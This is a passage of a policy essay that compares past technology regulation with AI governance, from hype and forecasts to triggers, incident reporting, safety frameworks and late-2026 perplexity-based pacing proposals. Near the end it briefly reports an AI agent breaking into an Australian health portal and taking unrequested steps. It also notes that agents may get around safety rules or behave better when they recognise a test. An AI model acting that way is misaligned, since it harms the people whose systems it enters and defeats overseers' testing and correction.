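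A different choice of forecasts gives nearly the opposite answer. The website AI Forecast Ledger tracks what it considers the loudest public predictions about AI. By August 2026 it had settled five of its 12 predictions, and the only one that had come true was that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The failures included predictions that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The two results are compatible because the site chose conspicuous claims and counts anything late as a miss, while Todd included many cautious forecasts and considered how early or late each one was.

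### The cases people remember

The choice of cases distorts the history of older technologies too. People who look for lessons about hype usually begin with promises that failed, because they remember those as hype. They tend to remember an underestimated technology as a surprise and leave it off the list. Anyone who judges hyped technologies from such a list is bound to conclude that they turned out badly.

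In a passage quoted in *Hype cycles, heroic journeys and the wizards of innovation*, Mullany blames biased memory for the belief that technologies normally follow Gartner's curve of hype, disappointment and recovery. People think of the technologies they use now and remember that many were overhyped at first and later recovered. They leave out the technologies that never recovered, because nobody uses them.

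Both mistakes lead people to overlook technologies that spread without much publicity. Text messaging and instant messaging became useful with so little attention that many businesses did not notice, and Linden and Fenn admit that such technologies are hard to detect in advance. A regulator who waits for excitement before paying attention will miss them.

The remedy is to record forecasts when people make them, including the pessimistic ones, and then check how each one turns out. LEAP, a forecasting panel that Todd took part in, does this for AI. Few people did it for earlier technologies, so there is no reliable figure for how often bold promises fail.

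### Four ways to be wrong

Even a complete record would not divide forecasts neatly into hype and good sense, because one forecast can be right in some ways and wrong in others. It can be wrong about the size, timing or type of an effect, or about the type of hazard.

Someone who called *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, hype would have been partly right about its dates and wrong about its revenue forecast. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked its numerical predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found progress at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75 per cent. At 65 per cent, a year's worth of predicted progress takes about 18 months. But the scenario underestimated revenue, predicting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

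Forecasts for self-driving cars and fusion have mostly been wrong about dates. The forecast of a trillion-dollar market for nanotechnology was mainly wrong about size. Forecasts for the human genome were also wrong about the type of effect. Francis Collins expected genetic tests to help healthy people avoid common diseases, but sequencing has helped most in finding the causes of rare ones.

Mistakes about the type of hazard are the most serious for safety, and they don't depend much on whether the technology succeeds. Reactor regulators concentrated on breaks in large pipes instead of small leaks, and people who worried about insurers misusing genetic data rarely asked what would happen to it if a testing company went bankrupt. Even a perfect forecast of reactor and genetic test sales would not have corrected either mistake.

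When people dismiss a technology as hype, they usually mean that it will achieve less, or take longer, than its promoters claim. If they can show which evidence is missing, a regulator has good reason to give less weight to the promised benefits and to resist demands for a quick decision, but much less reason to relax about the dangers. Some dangers depend on the technology working as promised, as discrimination by insurers depends on genes being able to predict illness. But a fusion machine can leak tritium even if it never produces cheap electricity, and a self-driving car can kill someone even if the company that built it never makes a profit.

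## What the cases share and where they differ

Comparing all seven cases helps show whether mistakes about hazards follow a pattern. The table mostly covers the United States and leaves out a lot.

| Technology | Main promise | Main fear | Who regulated | What changed the rules | Hazard missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Plentiful electricity | A meltdown near a city | AEC, then NRC | Loss of trust, the oil embargo, Three Mile Island | Small leaks and operators' mistakes |
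| Genetic engineering | New medicines and cures | New diseases | NIH, later with the FDA | Evidence about *E. coli*, Jesse Gelsinger's death | Patients' reactions to the viruses carrying the genes |
| Genetic testing | Predicting common diseases | Discrimination | FDA for tests sold to the public, laboratory inspectors | An act of Congress, a court ruling | Sale of DNA data after a bankruptcy |
| Nanotechnology | New materials and a huge market | Self-copying machines | EPA, EU chemicals regulators | A new European chemicals law, a delayed American reporting rule | Loose particles, at first |
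| Fusion | Commercial electricity by about 2030 | Escaping tritium | NRC and the states | A vote by the NRC's commissioners, then Congress | Too early to tell |
| Self-driving cars | Robotaxis everywhere by about 2021 | Cars hitting people | NHTSA and the states | A new administration, crashes | Operators who stopped watching the road |
| AI | Systems that can do any intellectual task | Catastrophe, even extinction | The EU, some American states, the White House | Elections, new products, a model's hacking ability | Too early to tell |

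The last column is the least certain, because people usually recognise a missed hazard only after it has hurt someone.

### Promise and loose rules

Nuclear power, fusion and self-driving cars fit the idea that big promises loosen oversight. The AEC let a company start building the Fermi reactor before the agency was satisfied that it would be safe. The NRC's commissioners rejected the criteria their own experts wanted for large fusion plants, and Arizona let companies test self-driving cars without applying for permission. Officials also thought they were competing with the Soviet Union on nuclear power, with countries that might attract fusion companies, and with California on self-driving cars.

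Genetic testing and nanotechnology don't fit the pattern of high hopes loosening oversight. Congress passed a law against genetic discrimination partly because promoters needed people to trust the tests, and high hopes for nanotechnology brought in funding for research into its risks. Genetic engineering is harder to classify. The NIH relaxed its rules in 1978 while commercial hopes were rising, but it also had good evidence that the laboratory bacteria were harmless. In 1996 the NIH director tried to abolish the RAC soon after a panel reported that researchers were overselling gene therapy. If high hopes loosen oversight, that report should have made him stricter.

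The pattern of high expectations loosening oversight fits AI in 2025 but not in 2023, when belief in the technology's power came with new rules. A narrower claim works better: high expectations loosen rules when officials think a rival will develop the technology first. In 2023 the United States and China signed the same declaration on the dangers of AI, but by 2025 American officials talked mainly about beating China.

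### Fear and the wrong hazard

Nuclear power and genetic testing are the best examples of fear directing attention to the wrong hazard. In nanotechnology this lasted only a year or two, because the argument about grey goo later helped people notice the risks of nanoparticles.

People can also fear a label. Marchant, Sylvester and Abbott (2009), in *What Does the History of Technology Regulation Teach Us about Nano Oversight?*, discuss Magic Nano, a German bathroom spray that made people ill in 2006. Activists called for a worldwide moratorium on nanotechnology. When the German government announced that the spray contained no nanotechnology, interest in the case quickly faded, although the victims' injuries were no less serious.

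Other cases don't fit this pattern well. People correctly feared that self-driving cars would hit someone. Fusion has caused too little public fear to misdirect anyone. The biologists of 1974 feared a danger that apparently did not exist in the bacteria they were using, but their fear led to a committee that was useful when doctors began putting genes into patients. For AI, the experiments on extinction warnings did not find that the warnings distracted people much.

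A warning may also look wrong afterwards because people prevented the harm. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, recalls President Kennedy's warning that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only ten countries have acquired them, and South Africa gave its weapons up. Kennedy may have been too pessimistic, or the controls that followed may have worked. Large pipe breaks in reactors may likewise have stayed rare partly because regulators worried about them.

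### Disappointment and lost attention

The third proposed pattern, that disappointment ends attention before the hazard ends, has the weakest support. Congress lost interest in self-driving cars during the slump, while test cars were still crashing. But NHTSA issued its compulsory reporting order during the same slump, and the NRC tightened its rules after American utilities had stopped ordering reactors. California also passed an AI safety law in 2025 despite talk of an AI bubble.

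Nanotechnology, by contrast, lost attention because it became ordinary. Bosso thought knowledge of its risks would survive mainly among the researchers the government had paid to study the subject. With genetic testing, the order was reversed, and officials gave 23andMe's customers the most attention when the company collapsed. Fusion is not yet a test of the pattern because no commercial plant has run.

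The agencies that kept paying attention had a legal duty to monitor machines that were already in use. Legislators and research funders can move on to another subject. Disappointment is therefore probably more dangerous when a technology's oversight still depends on legislators and funders, as AI's largely does in the United States.

### Accidents and forecasts

Marchant and colleagues argue that a single accident can undo years of careful regulatory work. Their examples are Three Mile Island, Gelsinger's death, and StarLink, a genetically modified maize that got into human food although regulators had approved it only for animals. Official investigations of each found serious faults in the oversight as well as in the technology. Bosso similarly thought that fundamental reform of American regulation might need a crisis of faith in science and technology. One of his examples, Rachel Carson's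 1962 book about pesticides, *Silent Spring*, was a warning rather than an accident.

Many of the rules in the seven cases also came from warnings or forecasts. The NIH guidelines of 1976, the law against genetic discrimination, the fusion rules and President Biden's order on AI all came before any serious accident of the kind they covered. But Elaine Herzberg's death at first changed neither Arizona's rules nor NHTSA's voluntary approach.

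So rules don't change mainly after accidents, but accidents and forecasts do seem to produce different kinds of rules. Officials acting on a forecast usually set up broad measures, such as a committee or a reporting duty. After an accident, they tend to fix a specific fault, as the NRC did with operator training. In either case, officials must be willing to act, and Congress seldom is. Marchant and colleagues point out that it usually updates a law only when circumstances briefly draw its attention to the subject, and may then leave the law alone for decades.

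### Expectations against their rivals

Expectations might seem important only because they changed at the same time as something else, so the most useful comparisons are those where one possible cause changed and the others stayed roughly the same.

- **Existing statutes.** The promises about nanotechnology and genetic tests were the same in Europe and the United States, but European regulators had newer laws to work with.
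- **Party politics.** Between NHTSA's refusal to require safety plans in 2020 and its crash-reporting order in 2021, the law stayed the same and hopes stayed low, but a new president took office. Crash reports are also easier to judge, so the comparison is imperfect.
- **Accidents.** Within months of Gelsinger's death the NIH went from weakening its oversight of gene therapy to strengthening it. The promise of the technology had not changed much in that time.
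- **Real evidence.** President Trump's change of course on AI between January 2025 and June 2026 is the best example, because the main difference was what Claude Mythos could do.
- **Expectations.** In 1974 there had been no accident with recombinant DNA and there was no evidence of harm. No statute required a pause, and there was hardly an industry to lobby for or against one. Biologists stopped their experiments because of what they thought might happen.

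These three episodes can't separate the causes, because several were present at once in each. In the 1950s the AEC had a promise to fulfil, faced Cold War competition and had a legal duty to promote reactors. Fusion companies made the promises, supplied many of the hazard estimates and lobbied the NRC. In January 2025 a new president took office in the same week that DeepSeek released its model.

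Industry lobbying is the hardest rival explanation to test, because lobbyists base their arguments on expectations. Fusion's supporters, for example, lobbied the NRC with a forecast that companies might leave the country. Lobbying also sometimes fails, as it did when business groups tried to stop the law against genetic discrimination.

Seven cases are too few to rank six causes, and the cases are not independent. Bosso found that early papers on nanotechnology often warned against repeating the public backlash over genetically modified food. Fusion companies likewise wanted to avoid the rules for fission. Still, expectations seem to have the most influence on when officials take up a subject and which dangers they discuss, while existing statutes and the party in power seem to matter more for what the rules contain.

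### Choosing a precedent for AI

Governments disagreed from the start about whether AI could be compared with earlier technologies. *Good governance as a response to discontents* (Ulnicane, Eke and colleagues, 2021) analysed 49 policy documents on AI from 2016 to 2018. An American document described AI's risks as similar to those of other transformative technologies. One from the European Parliament said that the arrival of the internet and mobile phones could not serve even as a starting point for comparison.

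Ulnicane and colleagues think there is plenty to learn from other technologies, because AI shares their novelty, fast growth and uncertain effects. But these features are so general that they fit almost any new technology, so they are little help in choosing a precedent. Ulnicane and colleagues also found that many of the documents warned that uncertainty about AI made it risky to regulate, but hardly any raised the same objection to voluntary codes of ethics. Critics they cite suspect that companies promoted such codes to delay binding rules, much as voluntary reporting delayed compulsory reporting for nanomaterials. The EU has since passed a binding law, so any delay there was temporary.

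The choice of historical analogy can settle the policy in advance. McCray (2013), in *Regulating Nanotechnology Via Analogy, Pt. 1*, observed that each definition of nanotechnology suggested a different historical analogy, and each analogy a different kind of regulation. The same thing happens with AI. *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (The National Interest, November 2025) used President Eisenhower's 1953 speech on atomic energy to argue for clear federal rules.

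Vermeer makes a more careful comparison of AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He asks what risks each poses, whether it has military as well as civilian uses, how hard it is to enter the field, and whether there is a physical object to control. If AI is dangerous, expensive and dependent on hardware that governments can track, he thinks parts of the nuclear oversight system may suit it. If it poses little risk, governments could leave most decisions to private bodies, as they did with the internet. If it is dangerous but cheap to develop, he prefers the cooperative approach used for genetic engineering and warns against repeating what happened with encryption.

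The American government treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export until the late 1990s. Determined users got it anyway, and American software companies probably lost sales. To satisfy the export rules, engineers built deliberately weak encryption into some standards. In 2023, researchers were still finding related security holes in a radio system for public safety organisations.

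Vermeer wrote in 2024 that scenarios of AI catastrophe were less detailed than those for nuclear war. That is less true now that models have taken over well-defended test networks. His first and third descriptions seem to apply in 2026. Training a leading model takes enormous amounts of hardware, but anyone can download some models that are nearly as capable.

### Critics of the Asilomar and nuclear comparisons

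The Future of Life Institute borrowed directly from the biologists. In 2017 it held an AI conference at Asilomar that produced 23 voluntary principles, and in 2023 it published a letter calling for a pause. Vermeer explains that the 1974 pause worked because the biologists were a small group who broadly agreed on the risk, kept to narrow technical questions and had a trusted body, the National Academy of Sciences, to bring them together. The later pause failed, in Vermeer's account, because AI developers had no such agreement, and many who signed the letter ignored it themselves.

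Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, object to the model even where it works, because they think it lets the people who develop a technology decide which questions the public may discuss. At a meeting in 2000, many of the original organisers agreed that their approach no longer suited new technologies, because opinions had become polarised and too much money was at stake. In an essay excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, Ben Hurlbut argues that scientific self-regulation may win public acceptance for a while but eventually leads to distrust.

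Paul Berg thought Asilomar succeeded because it stuck to risks that experts could deal with, and the critics object largely to that focus. But wider participation might not have changed the laboratory rules much, since the citizens' board in Cambridge reached nearly the same answer. Wider participation would matter more for AI, where many disputes are about jobs, power and privacy.

The nuclear comparison has different problems. Horowitz and Kahn (2025) argue in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, an essay for the website AI Frontiers, that AI requires no scarce, indispensable material like enriched uranium. Advanced chips come close, but smugglers have got them into China, and better software can partly replace them. Horowitz and Kahn also think the comparison inflates expectations about how far governments can control the spread of AI models. Röhrlich,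 a historian of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which promotes and inspects civilian nuclear technology, adds in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that governments adopted the nuclear controls they could agree on, not the most foolproof ones.

These objections are mostly about nuclear weapons. They weaken comparisons with nuclear power safety much less, where the lesson might be that one agency should not both promote reactors and regulate them. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works and found that studies of domestic safety rules were fairly optimistic about adapting nuclear methods. She also argues that an analogy can be useful without a close resemblance, for example by showing that a method that worked for uranium would fail for software. That seems right, though it means history is more useful for ruling out policies than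 for recommending them.

### Four differences that matter

AI is moving faster than the older technologies did. The EPA took nine years to go from asking companies for data on nanomaterials to requiring it, and ChatGPT is only four years old. Hatz suggests that the most relevant analogy may change faster than researchers can study it. The older cases are therefore good evidence of how slowly agencies usually work, but a poor guide to how much time regulators have to act on AI.

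Private companies also own most AI research. The AEC at first owned all the fissionable material in the United States, and the NIH could threaten a biologist's grant. Neither form of control would have much effect on OpenAI, which cited competition and safety when it withheld details of how it trained GPT-4, Quartz reported. Self-driving cars, fusion and consumer genetic tests are closer precedents in this respect because private companies developed them too, and regulators had to rely on permits and legal orders.

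When a technology has many uses, it is hard to decide what to regulate. Nanotechnology had this problem too, and Bosso asked whether the rules should cover a material's composition, behavior or use. Marchant and colleagues warn against rules that single out a technique. The EU regulates a herbicide-resistant crop more strictly if it was made by genetic engineering than by radiation or chemicals, even though those older methods may cause many more unknown mutations. By the same reasoning, a biased hiring program does the same harm whether or not it uses AI. Horowitz and Kahn would therefore rely mainly on existing agencies and standards for each use. But a model that can break into networks is dangerous before anyone has chosen a use for it, so rules for each use would not cover that danger.

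The last difference is that AI systems can act by themselves. Unlike a reactor, an AI agent may look for a way around a safety rule or take steps that nobody asked for, as one did when it broke into the Australian health portal. An agent that can recognise a test might also behave better during it than afterwards. Self-driving cars make their own decisions too, though only about driving, and Vermeer suggests in a footnote that they deserve a separate comparison.

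Like AI agents, engineered bacteria act without instructions, since they can multiply and spread. The weakened strains that the biologists chose at Asilomar were still useful for research, but an AI agent that cannot use the internet or run programs loses much of what customers pay for.

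## Which rules keep working when expectations change

Regulators can't reliably tell a sound forecast from an inflated one, but some rules depend on forecasts much less than others. A duty to report self-driving car crashes applies in the same way whether the cars are about to become widespread or their makers are about to go out of business. Several other kinds of rules share this advantage to some degree, and most have been used long enough for their weaknesses to be known.

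### Triggers

Officials can agree in advance on the rule that will apply if a measurement reaches a trigger, even if they disagree about when or whether that will happen. The NRC's definition of a "near-term" fusion machine has this advantage because it refers to physical characteristics instead of dates. American air pollution law also uses triggers. The EPA sets limits for common pollutants and monitors the air nationwide, and if an area exceeds a limit, the state has to produce a plan for cleaning it up.

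An example with invented numbers shows what a trigger can save. Suppose a hazard, if real, will do 100 units of harm, and a precaution that costs 10 would prevent 80 of them. A government can take the precaution now, never take it, or pay 1 for monitoring and take it only if the monitors find the hazard. With this last policy, the trigger, the precaution comes late, which adds 10 units of harm. If the hazard is real, the government with a trigger therefore pays 10 for the precaution and suffers 20 + 10 = 30 units of harm, a total of 40, plus 1 for monitoring. The table gives the average cost of each policy at two probabilities that the hazard is real.

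| Policy | Hazard has a 5% chance of being real | Hazard has a 50% chance of being real |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | 10 + 0.05 × 20 = 11 | 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20 |
| Wait, and never take the precaution | 0.05 × 100 = 5 | 0.5 × 100 = 50 |
| Trigger, if delay adds 10 units of harm | 1 + 0.05 × 40 = 3 | 1 + 0.5 × 40 = 21 |
| Trigger, if delay adds 60 units of harm | 1 + 0.05 × 90 = 5.5 | 1 + 0.5 × 90 = 46 |

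If the government believes the 5 per cent forecast and waits, but the true figure is 50 per cent, it loses 50 on average when it could have lost 20. With a quick trigger, it loses 3 on average if the true figure is 5 per cent, which is the best result available, and 21 if it is 50 per cent, which is only 1 more than the best. The government can therefore choose the quick trigger without knowing which forecast is right.

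But if delay adds 60 units of harm, the trigger leads to a loss of 46 units at the higher probability, more than twice the loss from acting at once. With the quick response, the trigger gives the smallest loss of any policy at probabilities between about 2 and 45 per cent. With the slow response, it does so only between 10 and 13 per cent. So triggers protect against wrong forecasts only if the response is fast enough. An agency that still has to hire inspectors or ask for new legal powers after the trigger is reached would have a slow response.

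### Compulsory incident reporting

Incident reports record what has already gone wrong, so their value doesn't depend on anyone's prediction. Companies may report little when reporting is voluntary, as they did under the EPA's scheme for nanomaterials. Even a legal duty to report isn't always enough, because someone has to recognise the incident first.

The American system for reporting bad reactions to medicines relied on busy doctors to suspect that a drug had caused a patient's new illness, doubt their own choice of treatment, and then take the trouble to write a report (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010, *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*). By contrast, anyone can see that an air bag has inflated. Incidents with AI agents are often more like drug reactions, since a company may not notice that its agent has entered someone else's system, or may not agree that this was an incident.

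Aviation has a voluntary scheme that works better than the EPA's did. Since 1976 NASA, which can't punish pilots, has collected confidential reports of mistakes and near misses. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) generally doesn't fine a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days. Pilots therefore gain protection from fines by reporting, while companies that reported on their nanomaterials to the EPA mostly took on a risk. A regulator might sensibly require reports of serious harm and also run a voluntary scheme that protects people who report near misses.

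### Regulators separate from promoters

The Atomic Energy Commission's dual mandate gave it reasons to keep bad news quiet. Air safety offers evidence about what happens when a government removes such a conflict. In 1972 a cargo door blew off a DC-10 airliner over Ontario, and accident investigators at the NTSB recommended design changes. The FAA let the manufacturer make them voluntarily. Two years later the cargo door of another DC-10 failed near Paris, and all 346 people on board died.

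The NTSB was then part of the Department of Transportation, like the FAA. Congress made it independent in 1975. It can't order anyone to act, but according to McCray and colleagues it has issued well over 10,000 recommendations, and the authorities responsible have carried out more than 80 per cent of them. An agency that turns down a recommendation has to do so in public, as NHTSA did after Elaine Herzberg's death.

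Legally separating safety oversight from promotion doesn't help much if the regulator depends on the company for its knowledge. Congress removed the FAA's duty to promote aviation in 1996, but the agency continued to let Boeing employees do much of the certification of Boeing's aircraft. After two 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019, investigators found that FAA staff had not fully understood the software involved.

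Governments have not clearly separated the job of promoting AI from the job of overseeing it. The American institute that tests models belongs to the Department of Commerce, and the British one belongs to a department that also promotes technology. The European Commission enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models while trying to build up a European AI industry. Overseers' lack of knowledge may be easier to reduce. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations, who would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and would also report incidents. But these evaluators would be there at the company's invitation, so their position would be less secure than that of inspectors it had to admit.

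### Scheduled reviews

Most rules stay in force until someone makes the effort to change them. Wansley (2016), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis as a Commitment Device*, points out that cost-benefit analysis can at best fit a rule to the facts on the day an agency issues it. Knowledge then improves and technology gets cheaper, while the agency turns to other priorities.

Presidents from Carter to Clinton told American agencies to review their old rules, with little visible result. McCray and colleagues looked at 32 reported review schemes. They dropped more than half because they could not confirm that anyone had carried the scheme out or because it had not changed any rule of substance. Some of the remaining schemes changed rules without collecting new evidence, while others collected evidence without changing rules. NHTSA, for example, studied the effects of its past safety rules, but its staff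 didn't know of anyone using the studies to revise the rules. Only five schemes both reopened a rule and gathered evidence for the purpose, which McCray and colleagues call planned adaptation.

The best developed of the five covers air pollution. Since 1980 the EPA has had to review its limit for each major pollutant every five years. Outside scientists check the agency's summary of the research before its policy officials consider changing the limit. Through these reviews, the EPA moved from measuring all airborne particles to measuring those under 10 micrometres, and later added a limit for those under 2.5, as studies linked the smaller ones most strongly to illness. Congress also paid for ten years of research to inform the coming reviews. The limit was worth getting right because, by estimates that McCray and colleagues cite, controlling these particles provides roughly two thirds of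 the measured benefits of all federal regulation.

The EPA has often missed the five-year deadline, and it began several reviews only after opponents sued and courts ordered it to. The deadline was still useful because it gave opponents grounds to sue. It also gave researchers a reason to study the question, since few people will pay for evidence about a decision nobody plans to reopen.

In all five schemes, the people who assess the evidence are separate from those who decide on the rule. McCray and colleagues also found that outsiders, such as Congress, had generally imposed planned adaptation on the agencies. The agencies had some good reasons to resist. A rule that may soon change is harder to enforce on companies, and officials with small budgets would rather spend them on new problems.

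Regulators can also build the review into a permit. *Lessons of the Past* (Oye, 2016) describes "adaptive licensing" of medicines, in which a regulator approves a drug earlier but only for a limited group of patients. The regulator then follows those patients closely and adjusts the licence as results come in. This would suit a technology whose promoters say they need real-world experience, as long as the regulator is prepared to withdraw the licence.

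### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause puts more pressure on legislators than a scheduled review does, because the rule ends if they do nothing. Congress wrote the Price-Anderson Act, which limited the nuclear industry's liability for accidents, to last ten years. When it renewed the law in 1975, it began shifting the cost of compensation from taxpayers to reactor owners, so the expiry date did lead to some rethinking. Later renewals were longer, and the 2024 renewal lasts until 2065.

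Safety rules can expire when hardly anyone wants them to. The US programme for protecting high-risk chemical plants against terrorists expired in July 2023, although nothing had happened to suggest that the plants were safer. The House of Representatives had voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but one senator blocked a quick vote in the Senate.

A sunset clause helps whoever benefits when legislators fail to act, so it suits exemptions and privileges better than protections. The draft by Obernolte and Trahan uses one well in limiting its override of state AI laws to three years, because the states would get their powers back if Congress could not agree.

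### Protected safety budgets

Safety research needs money even when nobody is worried or when enthusiasts want the money for something else. The Atomic Energy Commission took money from the safety of existing reactors to develop a future one. In a less dramatic case, the panel that sets recommended amounts of vitamins and minerals for Americans used to update them about every five years, but its core funding from the NIH ended in 1995. Since then it has had to find sponsors for each review. According to McCray and colleagues, the 2008 review of vitamin D and calcium had nine sponsors.

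One remedy is to reserve a fixed share of a research programme's budget for safety, as the Human Genome Project did for its ethics work. This keeps safety funding from being overlooked, but the amount still rises and falls with enthusiasm for the programme, and the funding ends when the programme does. A technology may cause most of its harm after that, when people are using it.

Fees from the regulated companies last longer, and the NRC gets most of its budget this way. But the companies may influence what the fees pay for. Drug companies began paying the FDA for faster reviews in 1992, and for about ten years the agency could not use that money to monitor medicines already on sale. If governments charged AI developers a similar fee, they would need to make sure it paid for work after a model's release as well as before.

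### Anticipatory governance

Triggers and reporting rules work only if someone has thought of the right thing to measure or report. Anticipatory governance is supposed to help with this. David Guston of Arizona State University, its best-known advocate, describes three parts: thinking through several plausible futures, involving the public early, and having social scientists work alongside researchers in laboratories.

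Involving the public early can reveal concerns about a new technology. *Researching technoscientific concerns in-the-making* (Macnaghten, 2010) reports on discussions about nanotechnology held in 2005 with five groups in Manchester and London. Each group met twice for two hours and looked into the subject between meetings. Most people knew nothing about nanotechnology at first. They became enthusiastic about its medical uses and then grew uneasy, mainly about who would control it. In one group of mothers, a woman who had liked the idea of nanoscale anti-wrinkle cream said a week later that she "wouldn't touch it now with a barge pole". She wanted products kept off the market until the rules had caught up.

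Groups of ordinary people, given a few hours to think, identified loose particles in cosmetics as a problem eight years before European labels had to mention them. The Royal Society had already raised the concern in 2004, so the groups mainly showed that the public would care. Nothing obliged regulators to respond, which is the chief weakness of anticipatory governance. Bosso ranks such early methods as the hardest to make work because they have to change established habits and overcome established power.

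The philosopher Alfred Nordmann made a deeper objection in a 2007 critique of what he called speculative ethics. He opposed arguments of the form "if this becomes possible, then we must deal with its consequences now". For example, someone might say that if brain implants could one day multiply memory, we would need rules about who gets them. By the end of the argument, people are treating the implants as if they were coming. Nordmann thought such arguments wasted scarce ethical attention on imaginary problems when real ones needed it.

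Guston answers this kind of criticism by distinguishing anticipation from prediction. He compares anticipation to physical exercise, which makes a person fitter for whatever comes. The comparison is convincing for general abilities, such as a ministry having experts it can call, but less so for detailed rules about one imagined product. Nordmann's warning is a good reason to ask how many steps still separate a technology from its imagined effect, but it would not have justified ignoring AI systems that could break into computer networks, since these existed by 2026.

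### Thresholds for AI

European legislators had good reasons for basing the AI Act's threshold for general-purpose models on the amount of computing used in training (10²⁵ operations). *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that improving models meant using ever more chips and electricity, which regulators could track. Research on scaling also let them roughly predict how capable the next model would be.

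That link has since weakened. Developers first train a model to predict huge amounts of text, a stage called pretraining. They then improve it by other methods, especially reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, from the research group Epoch AI, points out that these methods differ in how much ability they add for a given amount of computing. Two models trained with the same number of operations may therefore differ greatly in what they can do.

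The Act lets the European Commission change the threshold or add other measures without a new law, though the European Parliament and the member states have at least three months to object. The Commission can also designate a particular model below the threshold. These powers make the Act much more adaptable than Biden's order was, provided the Commission has the staff and the will to use them.

California's law, SB 53, covers developers of AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and explicitly counts later training such as reinforcement learning. Its strictest duties apply to those that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. These larger developers must publish a safety framework, review it every year and explain any important change within 30 days. All covered developers must report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.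 From 2027 a state department must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, but only the legislature can change them. SB 53 therefore combines a computing threshold with compulsory reporting and a scheduled review. Its maximum fine of $1 million per violation is small for companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

The safety frameworks contain more triggers. A company typically lists dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and promises stronger safeguards once its tests show that a model has them. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed such a threshold, though it had not yet established that it had. Acting while still in doubt reduces a serious drawback of triggers, which is that safeguards can arrive late.

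But companies write these frameworks themselves and can change them. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework to say it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. SB 53 lets California penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework, though not for choosing a weaker one.

### The pacing proposals of late 2026

In November 2026, leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic proposed ways to slow AI development. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), suggested perplexity as a measure that developers could share in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a pretrained model predicts text it hasn't seen. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely continuations. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, also called the loss. Lower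 values of either mean better prediction.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they won't cross until they reach specified milestones in understanding and monitoring AI. One milestone would be a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning. Pachocki predicts that important new abilities will appear when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, in a post quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026).

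Models could pass through that range quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates from OpenAI's figures that the score fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.70 to 0.68 would have taken models about 11 months at the earlier pace. At the later pace it would take less than seven weeks, which is about half the time European legislators have to object to a new threshold. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, also describes political institutions as very slow.

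On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman endorsed Pachocki's idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want developers to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the statement leaves out what the first limit is, who would check it and what would happen to a company that crossed it. The proposal can't work as a trigger until someone settles those points.

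The same day, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what people want). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he calls this "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Anthropic has therefore given up significant time in that race, but it decides for itself when the delay ends.

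Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help improve later ones. Amodei wants legislation too, and Mowshowitz (2026) lists its five elements in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and measures to pace the most advanced systems. States could pass stricter laws. Mowshowitz agrees with much of this but considers Anthropic's own safety standards far too low.

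### Kaplan's objections to perplexity

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), welcomed Pachocki's proposal on 4 December and published the company's own loss figures. But he saw three problems with using loss as a limit. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网), sets them out with numbers.

Loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a combined measure of abilities and o1 scored 142.5. A limit on loss could even stop a less capable model while allowing a more capable one. GPT-4.5 would have reached the limit before o3 because its loss was lower, although it scored 137 and o3 scored 149.

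Developers could also cheat by changing the training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) raise the same concern in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. Their example is a hypothetical model that is very capable but never uses the letter Z, and so would presumably predict ordinary text badly. They still think a limit on perplexity would be better than nothing, though worse than other proposals for slowing down.

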